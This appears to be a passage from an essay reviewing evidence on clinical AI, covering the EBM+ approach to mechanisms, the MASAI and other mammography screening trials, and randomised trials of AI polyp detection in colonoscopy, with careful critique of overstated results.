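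This example may not carry over well to AI. The agency's reviewers check each substance against ten known characteristics of carcinogens, such as damage to DNA. Nobody has a comparable list of characteristics that make an image classifier dangerous. A review that takes over two years may also finish after the developer has replaced the model.

Critics also worry about bias, because EBM+ requires more judgements from reviewers than a simple rule such as "approve the drug after two positive trials", and a company could try to influence each one. Howick argues that emphasising mechanisms suits the drug industry, which would like approval without long trials. Holman and a colleague cite aducanumab, which received accelerated approval in the United States largely on mechanistic evidence and was later abandoned. Jones and colleagues reply that EBM+ sets a higher bar for calling a treatment effective.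 They recommend the cancer agency's safeguards, which include publishing conflicts of interest and using a fixed table to combine the reviewers' judgements. Williamson's main reply is that mechanistic and clinical studies have different weaknesses, so reviewers can use each to check the other, particularly as different teams with different interests often run them.

That independence is harder to achieve with commercial AI. A university laboratory can study a drug's effect on cells without the manufacturer's help, but it may have no access to a commercial model's weights or training data. The company that paid for the trial may then be the only source of evidence about how the model works. Williamson accepts that EBM+ needs more testing to see how susceptible it is to subjective choices, and Wilde mentions a proposal to try it in a pilot committee and compare its results with those of other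 methods.

### Three mechanisms in clinical AI

There is very little work applying EBM+ directly to machine learning. Williamson (2021) published a two-page note called *Evidential Pluralism and Explainable AI*, but the project's website, *Evidential Pluralism*, gives medicine, policy and law as its example applications. Applying the thesis to clinical AI therefore means extending it. The first difficulty is that "the mechanism" could mean the biology by which a disease leaves signs in an image, the computation that turns the image into a score, or the care pathway through which the score affects a clinician's decision, then the patient's treatment and then her health.

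Genin and Grote agree with Russo and Williamson that showing better outcomes is not enough and that researchers should also try to find out how the improvement came about. For an AI trial, they argue, this calls for evidence of the care pathway, which they call an "institutional and procedural pathway". A diagnostic model does not treat patients itself, and a clinician can ignore its output or may choose the same treatment she would have chosen without it. To understand a trial's result, researchers therefore need to know how the software changed decisions, and Genin and Grote recommend combining statistics with close observation of the kind used in sociology and ethnography.

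In an experiment they cite, Philipp Tschandl and colleagues studied dermatologists who diagnosed skin cancer with help from an AI system. Less experienced dermatologists tended to accept the system's advice even when it contradicted a diagnosis they were very confident about, and they benefited considerably. Experienced ones usually changed their minds only when they were unsure, and benefited only slightly. On the rare occasions when they gave up a confident diagnosis, they tended to switch to a wrong one. The size of the model's benefit therefore depended on who used it, and knowing its weights would not have revealed this.

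Genin and Grote are right that biology cannot explain how a tool changes practice, but it is still needed to explain how the changed decisions affect patients' health. They also think clinicians could settle disagreements with a model better if they understood its reasoning.

For AI-supported mammography, evidence about the three mechanisms is uneven:

| Mechanism | What people know | What remains unclear | What a trial adds |
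|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Cancers can appear as spiky lumps, tiny calcium deposits or distorted tissue | Whether images contain other signs that radiologists have not recognised | Further tests show which recalled women have cancer |
| Computation | The developer can inspect every weight and repeat every calculation | Which features of the image raise the score | Almost nothing about features |
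| Care pathway | The protocol fixes who sees the score and what happens at each threshold | How radiologists weigh the score, and how many extra detections improve women's health | Differences between the arms in recalls, detected cancers and interval cancers |

Mammography models rest on well-understood biology, unlike the network that classified faces as criminal. That biology makes it plausible that a mammography model responds to cancer, but the model could instead be responding to traces of the scanner or the clinic in the image.

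### Which mechanism matters for which claim

If the claim is only that the tool worked at the trial sites, the thesis requires a correlation, which the trial can establish, and that some mechanism exists that can account for it. It does not require a detailed description of that mechanism. The computation's existence is beyond doubt because engineers can repeat it step by step, so in this respect an opaque model is better understood than lithium. But the score may not have caused the benefit. Radiologists might have looked harder because the software was new, in which case the benefit could fade as they got used to it.

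Evidence about the care pathway can help to settle this. In the German screening study, for example, the software's score alone brought the 69-year-old woman's images to the meeting of radiologists. Investigators who traced every extra cancer in this way could check whether the pathway accounted for the whole difference between two arms of a trial, without knowing what in the images had produced the scores.

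The care pathway can also be more complicated than it was in that study. In the MASAI trial, the software marked suspicious areas and also helped to decide whether one radiologist or two would read a mammogram. A difference between the arms could come from the marks, from assigning the second radiologist to the right women, or from both. The trial can establish that the whole arrangement worked even if it doesn't separate these contributions. If the trial was good enough to rule out the alternatives, the thesis does not support the Explanation View for the sites that took part.

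Establishing that the tool will work elsewhere is harder. Under EBM+, reviewers ask whether the mechanisms in the new population are similar enough to those in the trial. Wilde gives the example of benoxaprofen, a drug for muscle and joint pain that did well in trials but failed in older patients. In mammography, dense breast tissue hides tumours and is more common in some populations, but the care pathway probably varies more than the biology. A clinic where only one radiologist reads each mammogram cannot benefit from software that saves second readings, and a hospital with no spare scanning capacity may gain little from earlier warnings, as Woznitza and colleagues suspected in their study of chest X-rays.

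Opacity causes trouble at the computation step. A region might send women with a family history of breast cancer to a newer scanner, and a model might learn to give that scanner's images higher scores. Radiologists would look more carefully at the images with high scores and find more cancers, because more of these women have cancer. A trial in this region would correctly show that the tool increased detection, and the mechanism behind the result would be real. In a region that assigned women to scanners arbitrarily, the same model would direct radiologists' attention to women who were no more likely than others to have cancer. The mechanism would fail there because the scanner no longer indicated risk, and nobody could tell this from the trial.

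EBM+ also accepts local testing as a way around this problem. Few hospitals can run their own randomised trial, but more often they can check whether the scores still pick out women with cancer. This check can replace knowledge of how the model computes its scores. To infer that accurate scores will lead to better care, hospitals still need evidence about the care pathway, including what clinicians will do with the scores.

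Safety is the hardest claim to establish with a trial, because a trial can miss harms that are rare or confined to a small group. If a harm has probability p, the chance of seeing no case among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when p is greater than about 3/n. Seeing no cases in an arm of 50,000 women is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 6 per 100,000. For a subgroup of 500 women, perhaps those with an unusual type of implant, the limit is about 6 per 1,000. The trial also gives investigators no reason to look at that subgroup unless they already suspect a problem. In the pneumonia project, researchers knew to worry about patients with asthma because they could read the rule that applied to them.

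Drug safety offers a precedent for using mechanisms in this way. Williamson describes a review of whether the antibiotic amoxicillin causes a severe reaction called DRESS, which is so rare that comparative studies could provide little evidence. Mechanistic evidence made the link more credible but did not establish it. A doctor might still reasonably avoid giving the drug to a patient who had reacted badly to it before, because a precaution needs less evidence than a causal claim.

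Similarly, a screening programme that learned its software was responding to the make of the scanner could suspend the software at clinics with different equipment before anyone had counted the missed cancers. It could keep using the software at the sites where the trial had shown a benefit.

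## Randomised trials of AI in mammography screening

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) included more than 100,000 women and is the largest completed randomised trial of AI in cancer screening. Sweden's screening programme, like others in Europe, uses double reading, in which two radiologists assess each mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Double reading also doubles the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The investigators wanted to know whether software could identify the mammograms that need a second radiologist, so that one would be enough for the rest.

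### How MASAI worked

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in southwest Sweden, and only 172 declined to take part. Once the images of the other 105,934 were ready, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned each woman to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. The women and the radiographers who took the images did not know the assignment, but the radiologists did because they could see the software's output. The radiologists, of whom there were only 16, therefore rolled a die before each session to decide which arm's mammograms to read. This made it less likely that the best readers would spend most of their time on one arm.

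The software was version 1.7.0 of Transpara, the program that Lehnen and colleagues tested as a third reader at six German screening sites. Its developer, ScreenPoint Medical, had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. The labels included areas in older mammograms where radiologists had missed a visible cancer. Transpara may therefore have learned signs that radiologists tend to overlook.

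Each examination in the AI arm received a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas and gave each area its own score. Radiologists could see the overall score from the start, but they had to read the images once before turning on the marks. Lång and colleagues report what happened to the first 40,000 women in the AI arm, apart from about 300 whose images the software failed to score:

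| Risk score | Radiologists | Marks available | Examinations | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | No | 30,464 | 6 |
| 8–9 | One | Yes | 6,351 | 30 |
| 10 | Two | Yes | 2,875 | 208 |

The first row cannot show that single reading was safe. Only one radiologist, who knew the mammogram had a low score, read each of these mammograms. If that radiologist missed a cancer, it is absent from the table. Many such cancers would be found later as interval cancers, and the investigators made the interval cancer rate their primary endpoint.

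They also meant the scores to influence the radiologists. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew that cancer was unlikely, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew that it was fairly likely. This risks automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically, but the radiologists do not seem to have been very prone to it. They were told to recall every woman with a score in roughly the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false positive, and they recalled only 39% of these women. The benefits in MASAI therefore came from an opaque model, and radiologists usually overruled its strongest warnings.

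### More cancers found with fewer readings

The investigators planned a safety check after the first 80,000 women, because radiologists might miss cancers with single reading. They could have halted the trial if detection in the AI arm had fallen to 3 per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5. This threshold was lenient, since a rate of 4 per 1,000, a fifth below normal, would probably not have stopped the trial. Radiologists found 244 cancers in the AI arm and 203 in the control arm, or 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000. The difference just missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052), and Lång and colleagues concluded only that detection was similar and the procedure safe.

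Two years later, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported cancer detection for the whole trial. The table combines their figures with those for interval cancers from Gommers and colleagues (2026).

| | AI arm (53,043 women) | Control arm (52,872 women) | Ratio of rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Invasive cancers | 270 | 217 | 1.24 (1.04–1.48) |
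| In situ cancers | 68 | 45 | 1.51 (1.03–2.19) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |

Radiologists in the AI arm recalled 83 more women than those in the control arm and found cancer in 76 more. They did 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the control arm. Lång and colleagues had estimated that this saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work for the first 80,000 women, assuming 50 examinations an hour.

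Most of the additional cancers were small. The AI arm had 58 more tumours of up to 20 millimetres and four fewer larger ones, and 46 of the 53 additional invasive cancers had not spread to the lymph nodes. An expert panel argues in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that this pattern suggests clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis, the detection of disease that would never have harmed the patient. That conclusion is premature, because harmless cancers also tend to be small and confined to the breast.

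The types of cancer found give mixed evidence on overdiagnosis. Among invasive cancers, the largest increase in the AI arm was in grade I, the least aggressive-looking kind (100 against 67 in the control arm). But the AI arm also had more triple-negative cancers, which are harder to treat (16 against 6). In situ cancers, which have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue, are a particular worry for overdiagnosis, especially those of low grade. Each arm had three low-grade in situ cancers in the milk ducts.

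The advantage in detection also seems to have grown during the trial. Subtracting the safety analysis counts from the final counts leaves 94 cancers detected with AI and 59 without it among the last 26,000 women, a ratio of about 1.6, compared with 1.2 among the first 80,000. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were getting used to the software and perhaps trusting it more, but the change is small enough to be chance. If trust is the explanation, it could eventually become a problem, since Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety might lead radiologists to rely too much on the software.

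### Interval cancers and the "12% reduction"

Interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening, and in retrospective studies 20–30% of them showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. The AI arm should have had more interval cancers if single reading made radiologists miss more cancers, and fewer if the software helped them find dangerous cancers sooner.

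The interval cancer rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 1.76 in the control arm, which made AI-supported screening non-inferior. The trial met this criterion narrowly, since the upper end of the confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates was 1.18 and the margin was 1.20. With two more interval cancers in the AI arm, the upper end would have been about 1.21 and the trial would have missed its primary goal, even though the AI arm would still have had fewer interval cancers than the control arm.

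Many reports presented the result as stronger than it was. The Lancet's press text, which appears in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), said that AI-supported mammography "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. ScreenPoint Medical's *MASAI RCT* (2026) also put a 12% reduction in its headline. The figure comes from the ratio of 0.88, the trial's best single estimate, but the trial did not establish any reduction.

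The 12% reduction in MASAI amounts to 11 fewer women with interval cancers. If AI made no difference, the gap between the arms would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 13 women, and a gap at least as large as the one in MASAI would appear in about four trials out of ten (p = 0.41). The data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

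At these rates, a trial would need roughly 570,000 women in each arm to have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction. Such a trial would be about eleven times the size of MASAI. Hall (2026) reports in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* that Gommers and colleagues acknowledged their trial was too small to show superiority.

The same caution applies to the types of interval cancer. The AI arm had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), larger than 20 millimetres (38 against 48), or outside the luminal A subtype, which has the best prognosis (43 against 59). The press text's claim of 27% fewer aggressive cancers comes from the last comparison. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated in the same way as for the main result, runs from about 51% fewer to 8% more. Gommers and colleagues presented these differences as descriptive. All three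 favour the AI arm, but they are not separate pieces of evidence, because the groups overlap heavily and the same tumour can be invasive, large and aggressive.

The evidence that sensitivity improved is firmer. Screening found 338 of the 420 known cancers in the AI arm (80.5%) and 262 of the 355 in the control arm (73.8%), a difference that chance would seldom produce (p = 0.031). Specificity was 98.5% in both arms. The gain in sensitivity was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density. Among women with extremely dense breasts, sensitivity was 71.1% in the AI arm and 60% in the control arm.

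However, most of the gain comes from the additional cancers found at screening. If the AI arm had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Sensitivity calculated this way can rise even if some of the additional cancers would never have harmed anyone.

Non-inferiority is still a substantial result when radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Whether or not the 12% reduction is real, a programme short of radiologists needs evidence that relying on one radiologist for most mammograms will not miss many more cancers. MASAI provides good evidence of this without anyone knowing which features raised the scores. The trial is close to what London asked for, a test of a model in a specified use against standard care. But interval cancers are still a proxy for survival, and the non-inferiority margin allowed for an increase of up to 20%.

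### Limits of the Swedish evidence

The women attended four sites, but radiologists at a single unit in Malmö read all the mammograms. The trial used one maker's mammography machines and one AI product. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* has since compared the version used in the trial with a newer one. Nearly all the radiologists had more than five years' experience, and only those with more than two years' could read mammograms alone. Less experienced radiologists might recall more women without cancer, or find it harder to reject the software's false alarms. Swedish programmes also recall few women, about 2% in this trial.

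The investigators did not collect data on race or ethnicity, because Swedish clinics do not routinely record them. Hernström and colleagues note that up to 35% of the target population has an immigrant background, so the participants were probably quite diverse. Without those data, researchers cannot use the trial to check whether the software worked less well for a particular ethnic group.

MASAI also covered only one round of screening. When a programme first uses a more sensitive method, it finds cancers that it would otherwise have found in the next round, so detection may rise at first and then level off. Later rounds could show whether detecting more cancers early leads to fewer advanced cancers. Experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's article on MASAI add that the trial has not assessed long-term outcomes or cost-effectiveness.

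### Choosing who gets an MRI scan

A second Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, used AI to select candidates for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) after a normal mammogram. MRI finds breast tumours that mammography misses, but it takes too many resources to offer to everyone, as Gudmundsson (2026) explains in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*. Researchers at the Karolinska Institute therefore used the program AISmartDensity to score mammograms that radiologists had passed as normal. They invited women with scores in the top 6.9% to join the trial, then randomly chose which participants would have an MRI scan.

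The Lancet published the main results on 30 November 2026. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI in Breast Cancer Screening?*, reports that the trial compared 1,315 women over 27 months. The endpoint was "early detection failure", which meant an interval cancer, an invasive cancer larger than 15 millimetres, or a cancer that had reached the lymph nodes. The rate was 4.8 per 1,000 women in the MRI arm and 26.1 per 1,000 in the other arm, or one fewer failure for about every 47 women assigned to MRI. The difference is large, but the rates represent only about 20 women altogether, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

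All the women in both arms had high AI scores, so the randomised comparison shows the effect of MRI on women the software selected, but not whether the software selects them better than another method would. The scores did clearly identify women at high risk, whatever features they depended on, though the evidence for this is less direct. MRI prevented 19.4 interval cancers per 1,000 women, so the arm without MRI must have had at least that many, over ten times the rate in MASAI's control arm.

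The investigators compare their result with DENSE, an earlier trial that offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts and prevented 4.1 interval cancers per 1,000. AI selection looks much better on these figures, but the two trials may have differed in other ways. A direct test would randomly assign women to selection by AI or by density.

Opacity is less of a concern in the MRI trial than in MASAI. A score that is too high leads to an unnecessary MRI scan, which radiologists can interpret without the software. A score that is too low leaves a woman with the care she would have had anyway, whereas in MASAI it took away the second radiologist. But according to *Искусственный интеллект подсказал, кому после маммографии нужна МРТ груди* (Хусаинов, 2026), nobody yet knows whether the approach reduces deaths, and the software is not approved for use in practice.

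### The EDITH trial in the UK

In January 2026 AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* described MASAI as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results. ScreenTrustMRI has reported since then, but it did not test AI as an aid to reading mammograms. EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), a much larger trial that does, began in the UK in November. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it costs £10 million and covers nearly 700,000 women over three years.

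The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), sets a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres. EDITH randomises clinic days rather than individual women, so everyone who attends a given clinic on the same day is in the same arm. There are three arms:

- In the control arm, two trained readers assess each mammogram.
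- In the second-reader arm, AI replaces one of the two readers.
- In the triage arm, AI scores the mammogram first. One person reads it if the score is low and two if it is high, much as in MASAI.

If the readers disagree, or a human reader disagrees with the AI, one or more experts make the final decision. In the triage arm, mammograms with very high scores always go to these experts.

EDITH should fill some of the gaps that MASAI left. The investigators will randomly assign each centre one approved AI product, and the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported plans to test five. They will also compare results by ethnicity, socioeconomic status and breast density. Near the end of the trial, they will run the products on stored mammograms to see which works best with each make of machine. This could reveal that a product fails on certain images even if nobody can say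 what it responds to in them.

The two primary endpoints are detection and recall. The investigators will regard one additional cancer detected per 1,000 women as a meaningful improvement, a figure based on MASAI. They will accept an increase of up to two recalls per 1,000 women as non-inferior, compared with an increase of about 1.5 in MASAI.

Interval cancers, MASAI's primary endpoint, are a secondary endpoint in EDITH, and the investigators will run the main analysis before counting them. The count will cover three years after screening, so it should include more cancers per woman than MASAI's did. Even so, with about 220,000 women in each arm, EDITH would need around 4.7 interval cancers per 1,000 women in its control arm to have an 80% chance of confirming a 12% reduction. It would need somewhat more if women who attend on the same day tend to have similar results.

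## Randomised trials of AI polyp detection in colonoscopy

Most of the evidence on AI in mammography comes from one very large trial, whereas AI in colonoscopy has been tested in dozens of smaller ones. These trials took place in different countries and used different products, so we can see how well their results agree. In a colonoscopy, a doctor (the endoscopist) examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes any adenomas they find (growths that can become cancer). Spada, Cesaro and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Precancerous Colonic Lesions*, cite studies in which endoscopists missed 26% of all adenomas and 9% of advanced ones, which are at least 10 millimetres across or look more dangerous under the microscope.

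### How the software marks polyps

Computer-aided detection (CADe) software works on live video. The endoscopist pushes the tube to the far end of the bowel, switches the software on, and inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing the tube. The camera system can produce 50 to 60 images a second, and a neural network searches them for anything that resembles the polyps in its training data. Spada and colleagues used GI Genius, a program that Medtronic had trained and tested on videos of 2,684 polyps from 840 patients. It beeps and draws a green box on the screen around each possible polyp it detects.

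The box marking a possible polyp has to appear almost at once because the camera keeps moving. Kader, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *A novel cloud-based artificial intelligence for real-time detection of colorectal neoplasia*, tested a system that sends the video to remote servers and back. The delay averaged 59 milliseconds and stayed under their 100-millisecond limit for 99.6% of the procedure time.

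The endoscopist then looks at the marked spot and decides whether it is a polyp and whether to remove it. Too many false alarms would make this tiresome. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* describes a Korean system whose developers cut false alarms from 0.0647 to 0.0078 per frame by training it on video and combining its results over five frames. At 50 frames a second, false alarms would fall from about three a second to one every two or three seconds.

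The software draws a box around a suspected polyp without giving a reason, like the scores in mammography, but the endoscopist can look at the spot directly and a pathologist can examine any tissue she removes, so they can identify false alarms quickly. A polyp the software fails to mark may go unnoticed, and the software cannot mark a polyp the camera never shows, such as one behind a fold.

### Parallel and tandem trials

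In a parallel trial, investigators randomly assign each patient to one colonoscopy, with or without the software. They usually compare the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Many also count adenomas per colonoscopy, because finding five adenomas in a patient raises the detection rate no more than finding one.

In a tandem trial, each patient has two colonoscopies, one with the software and one without, in random order. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Detection of Colon Polyps*, ran one with 150 patients, using different endoscopists for the two examinations on the same day. The usual endpoint is the adenoma miss rate, which is the number of adenomas found only in the second examination divided by the total found across both examinations. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted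 Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* lists a Japanese tandem trial in which the miss rate was 13.8% when the examination with the software came first and 36.7% when it came second, and a Chinese one with rates of 13.9% and 40.0%.

The tandem design slightly overstates the software's benefit. Suppose an endoscopist finds 70% of adenomas alone and 80% with the software, and a group of patients has 100 adenomas. If the software comes first, the first examination finds 80 and the second finds 14 of the other 20, so the miss rate is 14/94, or 15%. In the reverse order, the first examination finds 70 and the second finds 24 of the other 30, a miss rate of 26%. The software appears to reduce misses by about 40%, but it really reduces them by a third (from 30% to 20%). Tandem trials also cannot show whether the software prevents cancer, because every patient has both kinds of examination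 on the same day.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Polyp Detection* (Soleymanjahi, Huebner and colleagues, 2024) combined 44 randomised trials covering 36,201 cases. Advanced lesions are the most closely linked to later cancer.

| | With software | Without | Comparison (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies with an adenoma | 44.7% | 36.7% | Ratio 1.21 (1.15 to 1.28) |
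| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.22 more (0.16 to 0.28) |
| Colonoscopies with an advanced lesion | 12.7% | 11.5% | Ratio 1.16 (1.02 to 1.32) |
| Advanced lesions per colonoscopy | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.01 more (−0.01 to 0.02) |

The 44.7% may be an error, since the counts given with it (7,098 of 16,253) come to 43.7%, but the conclusion is the same either way. Withdrawing the colonoscope took about half a minute longer with the software. Endoscopists using it also removed almost two more harmless polyps per ten colonoscopies, or about one for each additional adenoma.

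*Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* reports from the same meta-analysis that tandem trials had adenoma miss rates of 16.1% with the software and 35.3% without. These rates imply that the first examination found about 30% more adenomas with the software. This is close to the 25% increase in adenomas per colonoscopy in the table, so the two designs roughly agree.

Dennis Shung, one of the investigators, called the findings on advanced lesions "discordant" in MDedge's *Value of AI-Aided Colonoscopy on Advanced Neoplasia Detection Unclear*, because the software increased the share of patients found to have such a lesion but not the number of lesions found per colonoscopy. The findings conflict less than the word suggests, because both are consistent with a small gain. The first amounts to about one more patient per 100. The interval for the second runs from one fewer lesion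 per 100 colonoscopies to two more, so it is also consistent with no gain.

Most of the additional adenomas must therefore have been small. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an Italian trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, in which the software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma of up to 5 millimetres from 26.5% to 33.7%, and the share with one between 6 and 9 millimetres from 5.8% to 10.6%.

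Endoscopists nearly always knew whether the software was on, although Wang and colleagues used a sham system to prevent this in one trial. In most trials the same endoscopists worked in both arms, so habits they picked up from the software could have carried over to the control arm. Soleymanjahi and colleagues suggest randomising doctors instead of patients in future trials, according to the American College of Physicians' *AI-assisted colonoscopy does not improve detection of advanced neoplasias* (2024).

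### Why the Spanish trial found no gain

Mangas-Sanjuan, de-Castro and colleagues (2023) designed a trial to test whether CADe finds more advanced lesions. They enrolled 3,213 people in Spain's screening programme who had tested positive for traces of blood in their stool. Endoscopists found advanced lesions in 34.8% of patients with the software and 34.6% without it, a ratio of 1.01 (95% interval 0.92 to 1.10). The share of patients with any adenoma detected was also similar, at 64.2% and 62.0%. Endoscopists using the software did, however, find more polyps of up to 5 millimetres, more flat lesions, and more adenomas in the upper part of the bowel. The main funder was Medtronic, which makes GI Genius, the software tested, so bias in the sponsor's favour is unlikely to explain the lack of a gain.

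The endoscopists were very good at finding adenomas without help, and Mangas-Sanjuan and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to less successful ones. The patients also had many lesions. Puig and Pellisé (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, call the result a possible "ceiling effect". Pellisé was also one of the Spanish investigators. If the chance of spotting each adenoma rises from 70% to 80%, the chance of finding at least one rises just as much in a patient with a single adenoma, but only from 97% to 99% in a patient with three. The detection rate can therefore stay almost flat while endoscopists find more adenomas.

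Software can add little to the detection of advanced lesions because endoscopists already find most of them. If they miss 9%, perfect software could increase the number found by only about 10%. The Spanish trial ruled out a large gain, but it could easily have failed to detect the benefit of software that found half the missed lesions, an increase of about 5%. Confirming an increase of that size at these rates would take a trial of about 24,000 people.

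These explanations work less well for adenomas in general. Spada and colleagues tested the same product on 1,009 Italians with positive stool tests, and their endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Advanced adenomas were about equally common in the two arms (21.3% and 20.5% of patients), as in Spain, but the software raised the overall adenoma detection rate from 59.8% to 67.6%. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, found their clearest gain among Taiwanese patients with positive stool tests, where the rate rose from 57.4% to 65.3%. A high prevalence of adenomas evidently does not prevent a gain, and the difference between Spain and Italy could be partly chance.

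### Experience and training data

Hsu and colleagues also compared endoscopists by experience. Among those with fewer than 2,000 procedures, the detection rate was 47.9% without the software and 58.0% with it. Among senior endoscopists, it rose from about 55% to 59%, so junior endoscopists using the software almost matched senior ones using it. The subgroups were small, and the difference between the two gains could be due to chance, but other trials had similar results. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) pooled randomised trials and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

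Two recent trials with experienced endoscopists found little benefit. The CADLY2 trial enrolled people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly increases the risk of bowel cancer, at nine specialist centres. The adenoma detection rate was 34% with the software and 31% without, not a statistically significant difference. The trial's first author, Robert Hüneburg, suggests in the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* that current software adds little when examinations are already thorough. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* reports rates of 34.5% with a program called EndoMind and 32.9% without it, among doctors with more than ten years' experience. These rates are too low for a very high prevalence of adenomas to explain the result.

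Kader and colleagues reported the most striking exception for large lesions. They tested a program called CADDIE on 841 patients at eight European centres, excluding people with positive stool tests. Large polyps and flat, easily missed serrated lesions made up about 20% of its training data, a deliberately high share. Endoscopists found 0.09 large adenomas per colonoscopy with the software and 0.04 without, a ratio of 1.93 (95% interval 1.03 to 3.62).

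If this result holds up, a change in the training data may have fixed a weakness of earlier products without anyone interpreting the network. But the result rests on only about 55 large adenomas, and the investigators excluded 132 of the 973 randomised patients, though in similar proportions from each arm. A trial that randomly assigned patients to CADDIE or an older program would be a better test of the training data's effect.

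### Harmless polyps

Several reports understate how many harmless polyps endoscopists remove because of the software. Kader and colleagues say that unnecessary removals did not increase, because 53.9% of the removed tissue was clinically relevant with the software and 53.4% without it. But endoscopists removed more tissue with the software, so the number of removals that were not clinically relevant rose from 241 to 323, or from 57 to 77 per 100 colonoscopies. In the trial by Spada and colleagues, harmless growths were 19.8% of the polyps in both arms, but there were 263 with the software and 203 without. Medical Xpress' *AI does not improve advanced colorectal neoplasia detection rate* (2023) reports a similar increase in a 2023 meta-analysis, from 0.34 to 0.52 harmless polyps per colonoscopy.

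Software can also increase polyp detection without finding more adenomas. In a trial of 390 patients, *Evaluation efficacy and accuracy of a real-time computer-aided polyp detection system* reports 2.91 polyps per colonoscopy with the software and 2.01 without, but slightly fewer adenomas with it (1.04 versus 1.12). The paper describes the adenoma detection rate as "significantly higher" with the software, although the rates were 40.0% and 39.5% (p = 0.888). Hsu and colleagues, however, found almost no difference in the share of patients who had a harmless polyp removed (4.6% with the software and 4.1% without).

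### Following patients to cancer

No completed trial has measured whether CADe prevents bowel cancer, but a trial called ACCEPT is designed to do so. The University of Oslo's *Quality of cancer screening programmes* describes a plan to enrol about 220,000 people from screening programmes in Europe and Japan, and 10,000 had joined by April 2024. According to CORDIS's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy for Cancer Prevention*, the investigators first ran a pilot in Poland with over 1,000 participants, and a blinded interim analysis supported expanding it. The Japanese registration, jRCT's *Artificial intelligence in Colonoscopy for Cancer Prevention* (2025), lists cancer incidence and mortality after ten years among the primary endpoints. The trial was still recruiting in November 2025, so full results are unlikely before the late 2030s.

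ACCEPT has to be so large because few people develop bowel cancer after a colonoscopy. The ten-year risk in the Polish screening programme was 0.38%, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *Colonoscopy screening lowered colorectal cancer incidence 19% over 13 years*. At that rate, an arm of 110,000 people would have about 420 cancers, and the trial would have an 80% chance of confirming a reduction of about 18% but could well miss a smaller one.

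Smaller follow-up studies will report on surrogate outcomes for cancer. Veeva's *longterm effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted colonoscopy on adenoma recurrence* describes one that is re-examining participants in a Hong Kong trial after three years to see whether those examined with the software develop fewer new growths.

### How consistent the results are

The table gives adenoma detection rates from six trials published in 2025 and 2026.

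| Setting | Patients | With software | Without | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, positive stool test | 1,009 | 67.6% | 59.8% | 0.012 |
| Taiwan, four hospitals | 1,356 | 58.5% | 53.3% | 0.05 |
| Europe, CADDIE | 841 | 43.2% | 35.9% | 0.03 |
| Europe, Lynch syndrome | 733 | 34% | 31% | Not significant |
| Outpatient practices, EndoMind | 914 | 34.5% | 32.9% | 0.656 |
| Trial of 390 patients | 390 | 40.0% | 39.5% | 0.888 |

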